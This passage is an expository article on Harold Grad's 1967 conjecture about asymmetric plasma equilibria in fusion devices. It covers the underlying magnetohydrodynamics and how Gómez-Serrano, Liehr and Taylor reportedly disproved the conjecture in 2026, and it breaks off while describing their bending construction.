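# Gemini 4 Argon and the 59-year-old fusion problem: what was solved, by whom, and how

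## What is a plasma equilibrium, and why does its shape matter for fusion?

A plasma is a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. In 1967 the American mathematician Harold Grad conjectured that smooth, doughnut-shaped plasmas in balance with the magnetic field that holds them exist in families only if they have a special symmetry. Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor (2026) disproved this in September 2026, in *Counterexamples to Grad's Conjecture*, with help from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Landreman (2026), in *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*, then used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro to find the first exact formulas for such plasmas with a finite rotational transform, a measure of how the field winds round the doughnut. Issan, Citrin and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind team working with Landreman, used Gemini 4 agents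 to generalise those formulas in *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry*. Google announced its AI model Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Later that month, Udinmwen (2026), in TechRadar's *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors*, and Qué! (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon tumba en horas una conjetura de fusión nuclear intacta*, wrongly credited the model in their headlines with breaking the conjecture within hours.

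### Why a magnetic field, and why a doughnut

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. The products weigh slightly less than the original nuclei, and the missing mass is released as energy. Nuclei are hard to join because they are all positively charged and repel one another, while the strong force that would bind them acts only over distances about the size of a proton. They have to collide very fast, so the gas has to be very hot. In the sun, gravity holds the hot gas together. For a reactor on Earth, the best candidate is the fusion of deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. *An Introduction to Stellarators* (Imbert-Gérard, Paul and Wright, 2019) puts the temperatures required at up to ten times that of the sun's centre.

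A plasma that hot cannot rest against a solid wall, because it would lose its heat and damage the wall. But its particles are electrically charged, so a magnetic field bends their paths into tight spirals around the field lines. The particles can hardly move across the field but move freely along it, so a straight magnetic tube leaks at both ends. The obvious solution is to bend the tube until its ends meet, forming a doughnut shape called a torus.

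Closing the tube into a ring crowds the field lines together on the inner side, making the field stronger there. This unevenness makes the nuclei drift slowly upwards and the electrons downwards, or the reverse, depending on the direction of the field. The separated charges set up an electric field that drives the whole plasma outwards to the wall. Twisting the field prevents this, because each line then passes through both the top and bottom of the plasma as it goes round, and charge can flow back along the lines before it builds up. Every working design depends on this twist, and much of the mathematics below is about how to measure it.

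### Force balance

Following each particle separately is hopeless, as Imbert-Gérard and colleagues point out, since every particle affects all the others through the fields. Physicists instead treat the plasma as one electrically conducting fluid, a model with the name magnetohydrodynamics, or MHD. An MHD equilibrium is a state in which that fluid sits still because the forces on it cancel at every point. Two equations define it:

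(∇×B)×B = ∇p

∇·B = 0

Here B is the magnetic field, an arrow at each point, and p is the pressure, a number at each point. The curl ∇×B measures how the field circulates around a point, and by Ampère's law it equals the electric current density (in units that absorb the physical constants). A magnetic field pushes a current sideways, and the cross product (∇×B)×B is this push, called the Lorentz force. The gradient ∇p points in the direction in which pressure rises fastest. The plasma pushes the opposite way, from high pressure to low, so in equilibrium the inward magnetic force exactly cancels the outward push of the hot gas. The condition ∇·B = 0 holds for every magnetic field and means that field lines have no loose ends. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues add the boundary condition that the field at the edge of the plasma runs parallel to the edge, so no field line leaves the plasma.

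It helps to split the magnetic force in two, with an identity from vector calculus:

(∇×B)×B = (B·∇)B − ∇(|B|²/2)

The term (B·∇)B is magnetic tension, which pulls a bent field line towards the inside of its bend, like the tension in a stretched elastic band. The quantity |B|²/2 acts like a magnetic pressure, pushing from strong field to weak. Beta is the ratio of average plasma pressure to average magnetic pressure. It matters to reactor designers because strong magnets are expensive and fusion power depends on the plasma pressure. For one of Landreman's exact equilibria, beta is 2/57, or about 3.5%, so the average magnetic pressure is more than 28 times the average plasma pressure.

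One short step from the force-balance equation does most of the work in this subject. Take the dot product of both sides with B. A cross product with B is always perpendicular to B, so the left side becomes zero, and what remains is

B·∇p = 0.

The expression B·∇p is the rate at which the pressure changes along a field line. Since it is zero in equilibrium, the pressure is constant along each line, however far the line runs. Physically, the magnetic force has no component along the field, so nothing could balance a pressure difference in that direction.

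The shape of the magnetic field matters because it determines where the pressure can vary. If a single field line wanders through a thick region of the plasma and eventually passes close to every point in it, the pressure is the same throughout that region, so the region can't have a hot, dense core and a cool edge. The plasma can keep a pressure peak in the middle only if the field lines stay on surfaces nested like the layers of an onion. These are called flux surfaces. Field lines never leave them, and the pressure is constant on each one.

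Flux surfaces in a confined plasma also have to be tori for a topological reason. Wherever the pressure gradient ∇p is not zero, the force-balance equation implies that the magnetic field B is not zero either. The field is therefore tangent to the flux surface (it lies flat along it) and nonzero everywhere on it. Among closed surfaces in ordinary space, only a torus can have such a field. On a sphere, or a doughnut with two or more holes, any continuous tangent field must be zero somewhere. The nested tori shrink inwards to a closed curve, the magnetic axis, where the pressure peaks and its gradient is zero.

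### How field lines wind

The toroidal direction runs the long way round a torus, around the hole, and the poloidal direction runs the short way, around the tube. *Diffusion for Fusion* (2025), a study of stellarator design with generative AI, defines the rotational transform, written ι, as the average number of poloidal turns a field line makes for each toroidal turn.

If ι = 1/3, a line that starts on the outermost rim of its surface has turned 120 degrees the short way after one trip round the ring and 240 degrees after two, and it returns to its starting point after three. Every other line on that surface also closes after three trips. Lines close like this whenever ι is a fraction of whole numbers, and such a surface is called a rational surface. If ι is irrational, the line never closes and passes arbitrarily close to every point on the surface. When ι = 0, lines run round the ring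 without winding about the axis, and when ι = ∞, they circle the tube without advancing round the ring.

In most designs ι varies from one flux surface to the next, which is called a sheared rotational transform. Even slight shear produces infinitely many rational surfaces, because there are infinitely many fractions between any two different numbers. In one of Landreman's examples, ι rises only from 2.2869 on the magnetic axis to 2.2878 at the edge, but that range still includes a surface with ι = 167/73, whose field lines close after 73 trips round the ring. The plasma must meet extra conditions on rational surfaces because their field lines close, and Grad's doubts about asymmetric equilibria began with these conditions.

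### Tokamaks and stellarators

Two kinds of machine supply the twist in different ways. An ideal tokamak is axisymmetric, meaning it looks the same after any rotation about the vertical line through the hole. Every slice through the tube is therefore alike, so a field that circles the magnetic axis the short way does so in the same direction in every slice. By Ampère's law, a current must flow through the loop this field makes. In a tokamak, this is a large current in the plasma itself. Operators have to drive and control this current, and its sudden collapse, called a disruption, can damage the machine.

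The stellarator twists its magnetic field mainly with external coils, which produce a deliberately non-axisymmetric field. If the magnetic axis bends out of its plane, or if the plasma's cross-section is elongated and rotates around the ring, the field lines can wind without any large plasma current. According to Imbert-Gérard and colleagues, the first stellarator experiments came before the first tokamak, but early ones confined plasma poorly and the tokamak took over in the 1960s. The stellarator has come back since the 1980s, as computers became good enough to design the shape.

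Axisymmetry guarantees both continuously nested surfaces and the confinement of single particles, according to *An Introduction to Stellarators*. Without it, the plasma's shape must be designed to provide them. *The DESC Stellarator Code Suite Part III* (2022) notes that field lines in a general three-dimensional field are chaotic, which flattens the pressure, as explained above. Even where nested surfaces exist, particles can escape from them. Some particles move too slowly along the field to enter stretches where it is strong, so they bounce back and forth in a weak stretch and never travel the whole field line. In a generic stellarator, these trapped particles drift across the surfaces and degrade confinement, as *Optimizing stellarators with hidden symmetry* (2025) describes.

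A designer mainly chooses the shape of the plasma's outer surface. When nested flux surfaces exist, the shape of this boundary and the profiles of pressure and rotational transform determine the whole equilibrium. *The DESC Stellarator Code Suite Part III* credits this result to Martin Kruskal and Russell Kulsrud's 1958 work. Designers have a large space to search, since a stellarator's external field has about ten times as many adjustable quantities as a tokamak's. It therefore matters whether exact equilibria of this kind exist, or whether computers are approximating something that does not exist. The question also applies to tokamaks, because real ones, as Landreman observes, deviate from perfect axisymmetry, sometimes on purpose.

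### From three dimensions to two

Axisymmetry makes the mathematics far easier too. Let R be the distance from the vertical axis, φ the angle around it and Z the height. If nothing depends on φ, two functions are enough to write down the field. One of them, Ψ(R, Z), gives the part of the field within a slice, and the other, I, the part that runs round the ring:

B_R = (1/R) ∂Ψ/∂Z,  B_φ = I/R,  B_Z = −(1/R) ∂Ψ/∂R

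Any smooth Ψ makes ∇·B zero. It also makes B·∇Ψ zero, because the two products in that sum cancel, so field lines stay on surfaces of constant Ψ. Draw the contours of Ψ in a single slice, sweep them round the ring, and there are the flux surfaces, without any further work. Only force balance is left. It requires p and I to depend on Ψ alone, and it reduces to one equation in two dimensions:

∂²Ψ/∂R² − (1/R) ∂Ψ/∂R + ∂²Ψ/∂Z² = −R² p′(Ψ) − I(Ψ) I′(Ψ)

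This is the Grad–Shafranov equation, named after Grad and the Soviet physicist Vitaly Shafranov. A prime means the derivative with respect to Ψ.

Some of its solutions are closed-form, meaning that one can write them out as explicit formulas. Issan and colleagues single out the family that L. S. Solov'ev published in 1968. Landreman uses a special case that fits on one line:

Ψ = (R² − 1)²/4 + Z²,  p = p_a − 2Ψ,  I = √(1 − 4Ψ)

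where p_a is the pressure on the magnetic axis. Checking it takes a minute. The left side of the Grad–Shafranov equation works out to 2R² + 2. On the right, p′ = −2 and I·I′ = −2, which again gives 2R² + 2. The magnetic axis is where Ψ is smallest, the circle R = 1 at height Z = 0, and close to it the cross-sections of the flux surfaces are almost round.

On the surface Ψ = 0.01, a field line that starts on the outer rim, at R ≈ 1.095, reaches the inner rim, at R ≈ 0.894, a quarter of the way round the ring. Halfway round it is back on the outer rim, and the second half of the trip repeats the first. The line goes round the short way twice in one trip the long way, so ι = 2, and the same holds on all the other surfaces. One of Landreman's two families of asymmetric solutions starts from this formula, and so does one of the Google team's families.

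### The symmetries a stellarator keeps

Most stellarators that lack axisymmetry still have some rotational symmetry. They consist of N identical segments, called field periods, so rotating the device by 1/N of a full turn leaves it unchanged. The German experiment Wendelstein 7-X has five field periods. Landreman's solutions have two, and those of Gómez-Serrano and colleagues can have any sufficiently large number.

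Most designs also have stellarator symmetry. Turn the plasma through half a turn about a horizontal line, say the x axis, which carries the point (x, y, z) to (x, −y, −z). In a stellarator-symmetric plasma the flux surfaces land exactly on themselves, and the field lands on its own reverse. Issan and colleagues write the rule as

B(Sx) = −S B(x),  ψ(Sx) = ψ(x),  with S = diag(1, −1, −1),

where x now stands for the whole position, ψ labels the flux surfaces and S is the half-turn. The minus sign is not arbitrary. Flip over a ring whose field runs anticlockwise and the field runs clockwise. One visible effect is that the slice through the x axis looks the same upside down. In computer codes the rule halves the number of coefficients to calculate, which is a good part of its appeal.

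Neither of these symmetries is among the exceptions to Grad's conjecture, which are continuous symmetries, such as axisymmetry, and reflection in a plane.

### The same equations in a fluid

The equilibrium equations also describe something with no magnetism in it. Leonhard Euler's equations for the steady flow of an incompressible fluid without friction are

(u·∇)u = −∇q,  ∇·u = 0,

with u the velocity and q the pressure of the fluid. Put u in place of B in the identity that splits the magnetic force, and the result is (∇×u)×u = −∇(q + |u|²/2). So u satisfies the plasma equations exactly, provided that the plasma pressure p is a constant minus the sum q + |u|²/2. That sum is the Bernoulli function, which is constant along each streamline. Field lines correspond to streamlines, electric current to vorticity (the local spin of the fluid), and flux surfaces to surfaces on which the Bernoulli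 function has a single value. The two pressures are different quantities, though, and the plasma pressure is highest where the Bernoulli function is lowest.

The match holds only for steady states. A disturbed plasma and a disturbed fluid obey different laws of motion, so a proof that one is stable does not carry over to the other. But an exact steady solution for one is also an exact solution for the other, and Grad's conjecture has attracted fluid researchers as much as fusion researchers. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues say the closest forerunner of their result is a construction by Theodore Drivas, Tarek Elgindi and Daniel Ginsberg, which concerns steady fluid flow in a periodic cylinder.

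## What did Harold Grad conjecture in 1967, and why was it believed?

Any analysis of a plasma's stability must start from an equilibrium, and in 1967 nobody had proved that a torus without symmetry has one. In *Toroidal Containment of a Plasma* (1967), published in *Physics of Fluids*, Grad compared the torus with a mirror machine, which is open at both ends, and judged the torus much more complicated. Flux surfaces might not exist, particles might drift out, and there might be no self-consistent equilibrium. *Flexibility and rigidity in steady fluid motion* (Constantin, Drivas and Ginsberg, 2020) quotes Grad calling a missing equilibrium "a more primitive reason than instability for lack of confinement".

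### From a remark to a precise statement

The conjecture began as one sentence, quoted in Landreman's paper on the exact formulas, in which Grad called it "very unlikely that there exist a general class of toroidal equilibria" with smooth pressure. He expected good behaviour only from "configurations of great geometrical symmetry", a phrase that Sato and Yamada highlight in *Nested invariant tori foliating a vector field and its curl* (2023). Grad was giving an opinion about what is likely, and his wording leaves open how general a "general class" would have to be.

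Grad listed four symmetries that permit smooth toroidal equilibria with nested surfaces: two-dimensional, axial, helical and reflection symmetry. In 1985 he reported that no further exception had turned up since 1967, and he stated the claim more precisely, writing that apart from the symmetric cases "there are no families of solutions depending smoothly on a parameter". A family here is a set of equilibria that one can move through continuously, for example by gradually changing the shape of the plasma. Even a very narrow asymmetric family would be a counterexample to the 1985 wording, but Constantin, Drivas and Ginsberg (2020) point out in *On quasisymmetric plasma equilibria sustained by small force* that a single asymmetric equilibrium with no others near it would not be.

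The same three mathematicians turned Grad's sentences into a formal conjecture in *Flexibility and rigidity in steady fluid motion*, and Gómez-Serrano and colleagues targeted that version in 2026. It concerns a smooth equilibrium, with no outside force, in a region with the topology of a torus or a cylinder. Under the conjecture, the equilibrium has plane-reflection, axial or helical symmetry if nested pressure surfaces fill the region, the field is nowhere zero except perhaps on the magnetic axis, and the equilibrium is not isolated.

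Smoothness means that the field and the pressure have derivatives of every order. This rules out sudden jumps in pressure and infinitely thin sheets of current.

Requiring nested pressure surfaces excludes equilibria with the same pressure everywhere, many of which have no symmetry. If the current runs parallel to the magnetic field at every point, the magnetic force is zero, so the pressure must be uniform. Mathematicians call these fields Beltrami fields, and the simplest case is a vacuum field, which has no current. Their existence theory is well developed, but they are no help in designing a plasma with a hot core and a cool edge.

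The condition that the field is nonzero away from the axis matters only on surfaces where the pressure gradient is zero, because force balance already guarantees a nonzero field wherever the gradient is nonzero. The exemption for the axis matters because the field of the first counterexample vanishes there.

An equilibrium is isolated if the only equilibria near it are copies made by rescaling or shifting it. Constantin and colleagues added the condition to capture Grad's word "families", and allowed that isolated equilibria might not exist. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues cite later work by Enciso, Kepplinger and Peralta-Salas, who found isolated steady flows on certain closed three-dimensional spaces (not ordinary space), so the condition may exclude some equilibria.

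A shape with helical symmetry, like a screw, is unchanged by a rotation combined with a shift along its axis. A torus of finite size cannot have this symmetry, since repeated shifts would carry the torus away from itself. In ordinary space, that leaves only axisymmetry and reflection in a plane as permitted symmetries. Reflection is a single operation, not a continuous motion like the rotation in axisymmetry, but it has a strong effect on the field lines. According to a theorem that Gómez-Serrano and colleagues cite, any symmetry that swaps left and right forces every field line to close on itself in an equilibrium with nested toroidal pressure surfaces.

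Some papers used a different version. Sato and Yamada (2024), in *Steady Compressible 3D Euler Flows in Toroidal Volumes without Continuous Euclidean Isometries*, remarked that Grad had left no formal statement and that there was no agreed standard of smoothness. In their version, a toroidal region without a continuous symmetry has no smooth equilibria except Beltrami fields. A month before the disproof, *Admissible Invariant-Torus Foliations for Steady Euler Flows* (2026) gave a similar version, in which every equilibrium with varying pressure must have a continuous symmetry. Both versions omit the exception for reflection and the isolation condition. Read literally, both were already false, because in 1970 Lortz had constructed toroidal equilibria with only a mirror symmetry.

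### Why the current becomes infinite

The case for the conjecture rests on what happens to the electric current. Write J for the current density ∇×B, so that force balance reads J×B = ∇p. Taking the cross product of B with both sides gives the part of the current that runs across the field lines:

J_⊥ = (B×∇p) / |B|²

The field and the pressure together fix this part completely. It flows within the flux surface, at right angles to the field lines.

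In a steady state, charge cannot pile up anywhere, so the total current must have zero divergence. The cross-field current generally fails this test by itself. The field strength varies from place to place on the surface, so more cross-field current enters some small patches than leaves them. A current J_∥ along the field lines has to carry the difference away:

B·∇(J_∥/|B|) = −∇·J_⊥

This is the return flow that the twist of the field makes possible. The left side is the field strength times the rate at which J_∥/|B| changes along a field line. Finding the parallel current requires undoing that derivative, which is impossible on some surfaces.

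Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Structure of Pressure-Gradient-Driven Current Singularity in Ideal Magnetohydrodynamic Equilibrium*, set out the standard calculation. On each flux surface, choose a poloidal angle θ and a toroidal angle φ that make the field lines straight. Then write both sides of the equation as sums of waves of the form exp[i(mθ − nφ)], where m and n are whole numbers. Differentiating a wave along the field multiplies it by i(ιm − n), apart from a factor that depends on the coordinates. Let u_mn be the size of a wave in J_∥/|B|, and h_mn its size in the divergence of the cross-field current, with the coordinate factor included. Then

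u_mn = i h_mn / (ιm − n)

On the rational surface where ι = n/m, the denominator is zero. The crests of the wave with those values of m and n run along the field lines there, so the wave does not change along a line and no parallel current can cancel it. For the wave with m = 3 and n = 1, this happens at ι = 1/3. On a nearby surface with ι = 0.334, the denominator is 0.002, so the parallel current is 500 times as large as h_mn. At ι = 0.33334, it is 50,000 times as large.

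Physicists accept an infinite current density in an infinitely thin sheet as an idealisation, because the total current through the sheet is finite. Here the total current diverges too. If x = ιm − n and the distance from the rational surface is proportional to x, the current through a strip beside the surface is proportional to the integral of 1/x, which grows without limit as the edge of the strip approaches x = 0.

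There are two ways to avoid this, and one can find both by following a single closed field line. After a full circuit, J_∥/|B| must return to its starting value, so the contributions of the right side have to add up to zero along the line. Imbert-Gérard and colleagues write the resulting constraint as

p′(ψ) · ∂/∂α (∮ dℓ/|B|) = 0,

where ψ labels the flux surfaces, α labels the field lines on a surface and dℓ is a small step along a line. Either the pressure gradient is zero on the rational surface, or the integral ∮ dℓ/|B| has the same value for every closed line on it. The second option is the Hamada condition.

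In the fluid version of the problem, the integral is the time a fluid particle takes to complete its circuit, because dividing a small distance by the speed gives the time to cover it. The Hamada condition therefore requires every particle on the surface to complete its circuit in the same time. For a plasma, the integral is the volume of a thin bundle of field lines per unit of magnetic flux, because the bundle is narrower where the field is stronger.

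An axisymmetric torus satisfies the condition automatically. A rotation carries any closed field line on a rational surface onto any other without changing its length or the field strength along it, so all the integrals are equal. A stellarator has no such symmetry, and *Steady plasma flows in a periodic non-symmetric domain* (2021) notes that the condition then fails in general if one chooses the profiles of pressure and rotational transform freely.

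### Too many rational surfaces

A magnetic field with a sheared rotational transform has infinitely many rational surfaces, with some between any two surfaces one picks. The field must satisfy the Hamada condition separately on every one of them, whereas a single rational surface would be manageable.

Setting the pressure gradient to zero on the rational surfaces does not work either. Rational surfaces lie arbitrarily close to every other surface, so a continuous gradient that vanishes on all of them vanishes everywhere, and the pressure is constant. Grad considered pressure profiles with a small flat stretch around each of the infinitely many rational surfaces throughout the plasma. Hudson (2011), in *Nonaxisymmetric, multi-region relaxed magnetohydrodynamic equilibrium solutions*, quotes him as calling such a pressure "very pathological". Kraus and Hudson (2017) worked out such profiles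 in *Theory and discretization of ideal magnetohydrodynamic equilibria with fractal pressure profiles*. The pressure falls only on surfaces whose rotational transform is sufficiently far from simple fractions, which makes the profile a fractal with flat steps at every scale. This avoids infinite currents, but the profile is not smooth.

Huang and colleagues questioned whether the pressure has to flatten. They studied a simple model, a slab of plasma between two conducting walls, and rippled the walls so that a sheet of current formed in the middle. Flux surfaces crowd together near that sheet, so their distance from it shrinks as the square of x instead of in proportion to x. The current density is still infinite at the sheet, but the total current is finite, and the pressure gradient becomes steeper there instead of vanishing. This weakens the physical objection to pressure gradients at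 rational surfaces but does not affect the conjecture itself, because an equilibrium with infinite current density is not smooth.

The resonance argument has a gap because it takes the magnetic field as given, when the field is one of the unknowns. It shows that a typical field fails the Hamada condition, but it does not rule out a special field that satisfies the condition on every one of its rational surfaces. Sorokina (2024) made this point in *Plasma equilibrium in non-axisymmetric systems*, presented at a conference in Russia. She said there was no mathematical barrier to such fields, although nobody could construct them in the usual simplified models, a flat layer or a cylinder. According to her, the lack of smooth examples had served for many years as an argument for Grad's hypothesis.

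Examples were hard to find partly because the equations are hard to solve. With axisymmetry, they reduce to the Grad–Shafranov equation, which is elliptic, like the equation for a stretched membrane, and mathematicians have powerful general theorems for elliptic equations. Without symmetry, as Sato and Yamada explain, the system is half elliptic and half hyperbolic. The hyperbolic half carries information along the field lines, whose positions are unknown until the equations are solved. Sato and Yamada rank the system among the hardest partial differential equations in mathematical physics, and there is no general theory of when it has solutions.

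Grad also had some direct evidence on his side. *Nonexistence of magnetohydrodynamic equilibria with poloidally closed field lines* (1995), a study from the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics in Germany, dealt with tori in which every field line closes after one turn the short way round. It assumed that the lower half of the plasma mirrors the upper half, and used computer algebra to expand the equations in powers of the distance from the magnetic axis. Higher orders added more constraints, which from the sixth order on ruled out one kind of asymmetry after another. The magnetic axis had to be a circle, and the elongation of the cross-section could not vary along it. For the finest ripples in the shape, nonexistence was plausible but not proved. The result looked like strong support for Grad, but it depended heavily on the assumed mirror symmetry. The first counterexample also has a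 circular axis and field lines that close the short way round, but it lacks that symmetry.

### What was possible before September 2026

Several constructions came close to an asymmetric equilibrium before 2026. Each gave up something that Grad's problem requires.

Lortz's 1970 equilibria still had a plane of mirror symmetry. Drivas, Elgindi and Ginsberg (2025), in *On the existence of fibered three-dimensional perfect fluid equilibria*, explain that if reflection in this plane turns the field into its own reverse, every field line closes. A line that starts on the plane meets it again on the far side. The mirror image of that path, run backwards, is also a field line, and it leads from the second meeting point back to the first.

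Lortz then made the pressure a function of the circuit integral ∮ dℓ/|B|, so all the field lines on a pressure surface share one value of the integral and the Hamada condition holds by construction. The iteration starts from a vacuum field. Each step computes the circuit integrals, sets the pressure from them, finds the current that this pressure requires, and then finds the field that this current produces, which the next step uses. For a small enough pressure, the steps converge to an equilibrium.

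Grad listed mirror symmetry as an exception, so these equilibria do not contradict his conjecture. Their rotational transform is zero, which Landreman describes as incompatible with magnetic confinement. It is also doubtful that they have the required nested pressure surfaces. Drivas and colleagues found it unclear whether the surfaces nest throughout the region, and Enciso, Peñafiel-Tomás and Peralta-Salas (2026), in *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type*, state that the surfaces do not form nested tori.

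In the 1990s, Kaiser and Salat wrote down exact equilibria in an infinitely long cylinder instead of a torus. The field lines are closed curves in planes perpendicular to a straight axis. The pressure surfaces have elliptical cross-sections, and Gómez-Serrano and colleagues note that the elongation and tilt of the ellipses can vary freely along the axis, with no axial, helical or mirror symmetry. As described, these solutions look like counterexamples to the cylindrical half of the 2020 formulation, which covers both cylinders and tori. Drivas and colleagues were more cautious, saying it was unclear whether the explicit solutions were isolated. For fusion, the question was in any case whether one could bend such a cylinder into a torus.

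Other constructions used a torus but were not smooth. In 1996 Bruno and Laurence proved that equilibria exist in tori that differ slightly from an axisymmetric one, provided the pressure falls in steps. Between the steps the pressure is constant and the field is a Beltrami field. Each step has a current sheet on a surface whose rotational transform is sufficiently irrational, which avoids the infinities at rational surfaces. Enciso, Luque and Peralta-Salas extended this in 2025 to any number of current sheets and to tori far from axisymmetric or even knotted. Enciso and colleagues also mention their own earlier construction without axisymmetry, in which the field is continuous but too rough to differentiate in the ordinary way.

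Constantin and colleagues kept the torus and the smoothness, but added a small outside force to the equations. They chose a direction of motion close to rotation about the vertical axis and altered the geometry of space to make this motion an exact symmetry. In the altered geometry, a generalised Grad–Shafranov equation gives the flux surfaces. In ordinary space, the resulting field is slightly out of force balance, and the added force corrects this. They proved that this force is at most a constant times the difference between the two geometries. If the chosen motion is an ordinary rotation, the geometry doesn't need to be altered and the force is zero. The bound doesn't settle whether the force can be zero for other motions, but they suggested that their method might lead to asymmetric solutions without any force.

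Sato and Yamada changed the physics in two further ways, by letting the plasma's pressure differ by direction (2023) and by replacing the magnetic field with the flow of a compressible fluid (2024). Smooth asymmetric solutions with nested toroidal surfaces exist in both cases. Sato and Yamada concluded that the original problem is difficult because it requires the force on the plasma to be the gradient of a single pressure and the magnetic field to have zero divergence.

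Approximate solutions were common too. Many authors expanded the equations close to the magnetic axis, and Weitzner found expansions for asymmetric equilibria that continue to every order. These were formal series, which do not by themselves prove that a solution exists. Sorokina and Ilgisonis (2024) announced explicit counterexamples to Grad's hypothesis in *Existence of true plasma equilibria in asymmetric magnetic fields* and called the problem resolved. Landreman lists this work among descriptions that linearise about axisymmetry, meaning that they treat the asymmetry as a small correction and drop its higher powers. If that is right, the solutions are approximate, and the question of whether exact ones exist stayed open.

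The last step before the disproof came in October 2025. Drivas and colleagues adapted Lortz's method to steady fluid flow in a periodic cylinder, where whatever leaves through the top re-enters through the bottom. They started from a fluid that circles the cylinder's axis at a rate that depends on the distance from it, and rippled the outer wall in a pattern that repeats m times around the axis. Lortz needed a small pressure to make the repeated steps converge. Drivas and colleagues used 1/m as the small quantity instead, so the pressure could be large. The pressure surfaces are nested, slightly wobbly cylinders. The ripples can be chosen almost freely, so the solutions form very large families. The solutions still have a mirror symmetry, and the cylinder is straight.

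### Which claim does a counterexample refute?

Lortz, Kaiser and Salat, and Drivas and colleagues constructed smooth exact solutions of the original equations, but in all of these solutions every field line is closed. According to Drivas and colleagues, Grad understood that asymmetric equilibria of this kind could exist, and his objection concerned fields whose lines never close. They therefore suggested restricting the conjecture to equilibria in which, on nearly all flux surfaces, a field line passes arbitrarily close to every point of the surface. A stellarator needs equilibria of this kind, with twisting field lines and no symmetry.

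So the first counterexample, whose field lines all close, refutes the formal 2020 conjecture but not this narrower one. Landreman's solutions with a sheared rotational transform refute both, because the surfaces with irrational transform far outnumber the rational ones. Grad's 1967 remark is harder to test. A "general class" most naturally means that a designer could choose the plasma's shape and profiles more or less freely and expect a smooth equilibrium to exist. A few special families of solutions do not establish that, even if they are exact.

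## Who first disproved the conjecture, and how?

Javier Gómez-Serrano, Lukas Liehr and Mitchell Taylor were the first to disprove the conjecture, in September 2026. They started from an exact solution for a straight plasma and bent it slightly, so that copies of it join into a ring. They then proved that a small correction restores the equilibrium that the bending spoils. Later authors agree that they were first. Landreman, whose exact formulas appeared the same month, credits them with having "falsified the conjecture". Enciso and colleagues, who published further counterexamples in November, call their work "a technical tour de force" and list them first.

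### The theorem

For any length L, the theorem gives a whole number N₀ and, for every N from N₀ upwards, a family of smooth equilibria on solid tori. A parameter λ, which runs over a short interval between 0 and 1/2, labels its members. In each equilibrium the magnetic axis is a circle of radius NL. The pressure peaks on this circle, and nested tori of constant pressure fill the rest of the plasma. The magnetic field is zero on the circle and nowhere else. The only symmetries are the N rotations about the vertical axis through multiples of 1/N of a full turn.

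These equilibria meet every condition of the 2020 formulation, so under the conjecture they should have axial, helical or plane-reflection symmetry. They are not axisymmetric because only N rotations leave them unchanged. They have no reflection symmetry, and a torus cannot have helical symmetry. They also lack stellarator symmetry, which Gómez-Serrano and colleagues would have listed because they count motions that exactly reverse the field as symmetries too.

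Under the isolation condition, rotated or rescaled copies of a single solution do not count as a family, as Cardona, Duignan and Perrella noted in *Asymmetry of MHD equilibria for generic adapted metrics* (2023). Gómez-Serrano and colleagues therefore treat two equilibria as the same if one can be turned into the other by moving, reflecting or resizing the plasma, multiplying the field by a constant, or adding a constant to the pressure. Members of their family with different values of λ still count as different equilibria.

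The 2020 formulation also does not specify how to measure whether two equilibria are close. They chose a strict measure, which compares the shape of the plasma, the field and the pressure, along with their derivatives of every order. Equilibria close in this sense are also close in any looser sense, so the result does not depend on the choice. The shape of the plasma does change slightly with λ, but Grad's 1985 wording does not restrict this.

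A weaker conjecture, that an equilibrium must have some symmetry, survived for a few weeks. Symmetry under rotation through 1/N of a turn would satisfy it. De Lacy and Sato (2026) disproved this version in November in *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group*, which presents an equilibrium with no symmetry.

### A straight column of tilting ellipses

The starting point is a straight column of the type that Salat and Kaiser solved exactly, with elliptical field lines that lie flat across it. To describe one cross-section, take a disk of radius 1 and a 2×2 matrix M that stretches it into the ellipse at the plasma's edge. A point y of the disk then corresponds to the point q = My of the plasma. Let y^⊥ stand for y turned through a right angle. The field and pressure are

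B = M y^⊥,  p = p_a − |y|²

with p_a the pressure on the axis, as before. The matrix M may change from one cross-section to the next, so the ellipses can turn and change their elongation along the column.

It takes only a few lines to check the force balance. Follow a field line at a speed equal to the field strength. The point y then runs round a circle at a steady rate, completing it in time 2π, and q traces an ellipse with acceleration −q. This acceleration is the magnetic tension (B·∇)B. The tension therefore pulls every point towards the axis in proportion to its distance, like a spring, and equals −∇(|q|²/2). Putting this into the identity that splits the magnetic force gives

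(∇×B)×B = −∇(|q|² + |B|²)/2

Since y and y^⊥ are perpendicular and have the same length, |My|² + |My^⊥|² equals |y|² times the sum of the squares of the four entries of M. If that sum is 2, the right side becomes −∇|y|², which equals ∇p. The divergence is zero because the field lies in the cross-section and its two in-plane contributions cancel.

So the only requirement on M, apart from being smooth and invertible, is that its squared entries add up to 2. In terms of the ellipse at the edge, the squares of the two semi-axes must add up to 2. The tilt is completely free. This leaves an infinite-dimensional set of exact solutions, and Gómez-Serrano and colleagues picked a small part of it in which only the tilt varies. The semi-axes are √(1+ρ) and √(1−ρ), with ρ positive and below 1/4, so the long axis is less than 1.3 times the short one. The tilt is

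α(ζ) = α₀ + δ(cos ζ + λ sin 2ζ)

where ζ goes from 0 to 2π over one field period, a stretch of column 2πL long. The ellipse rocks back and forth about an average tilt α₀. The small number δ sets how far it rocks, and λ, the same λ that labels the family, makes the motion slightly lopsided. Both terms in the bracket turn out to be needed when it comes to the symmetry.

This starting point avoids the trouble at rational surfaces. Every field line takes the same time, 2π, to close, so the integral ∮ dℓ/|B| is 2π for all of them and the Hamada condition holds. The construction keeps this property when the column is no longer straight, because its coordinates use the time along a field line as the poloidal angle. The infinite currents came from dividing by ιm − n, but here only the poloidal angle changes along a field line, so the divisor is m, a nonzero whole number. De Lacy and Sato rely on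 the same advantage in their construction, which also has closed field lines.

### Bending the column

The column closes into a ring of N field periods if each period bends through 1/N of a full turn. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues replaced 1/N with a continuous curvature ε, where ε = 0 is the straight column, and tried to solve the equations for all small ε at once.

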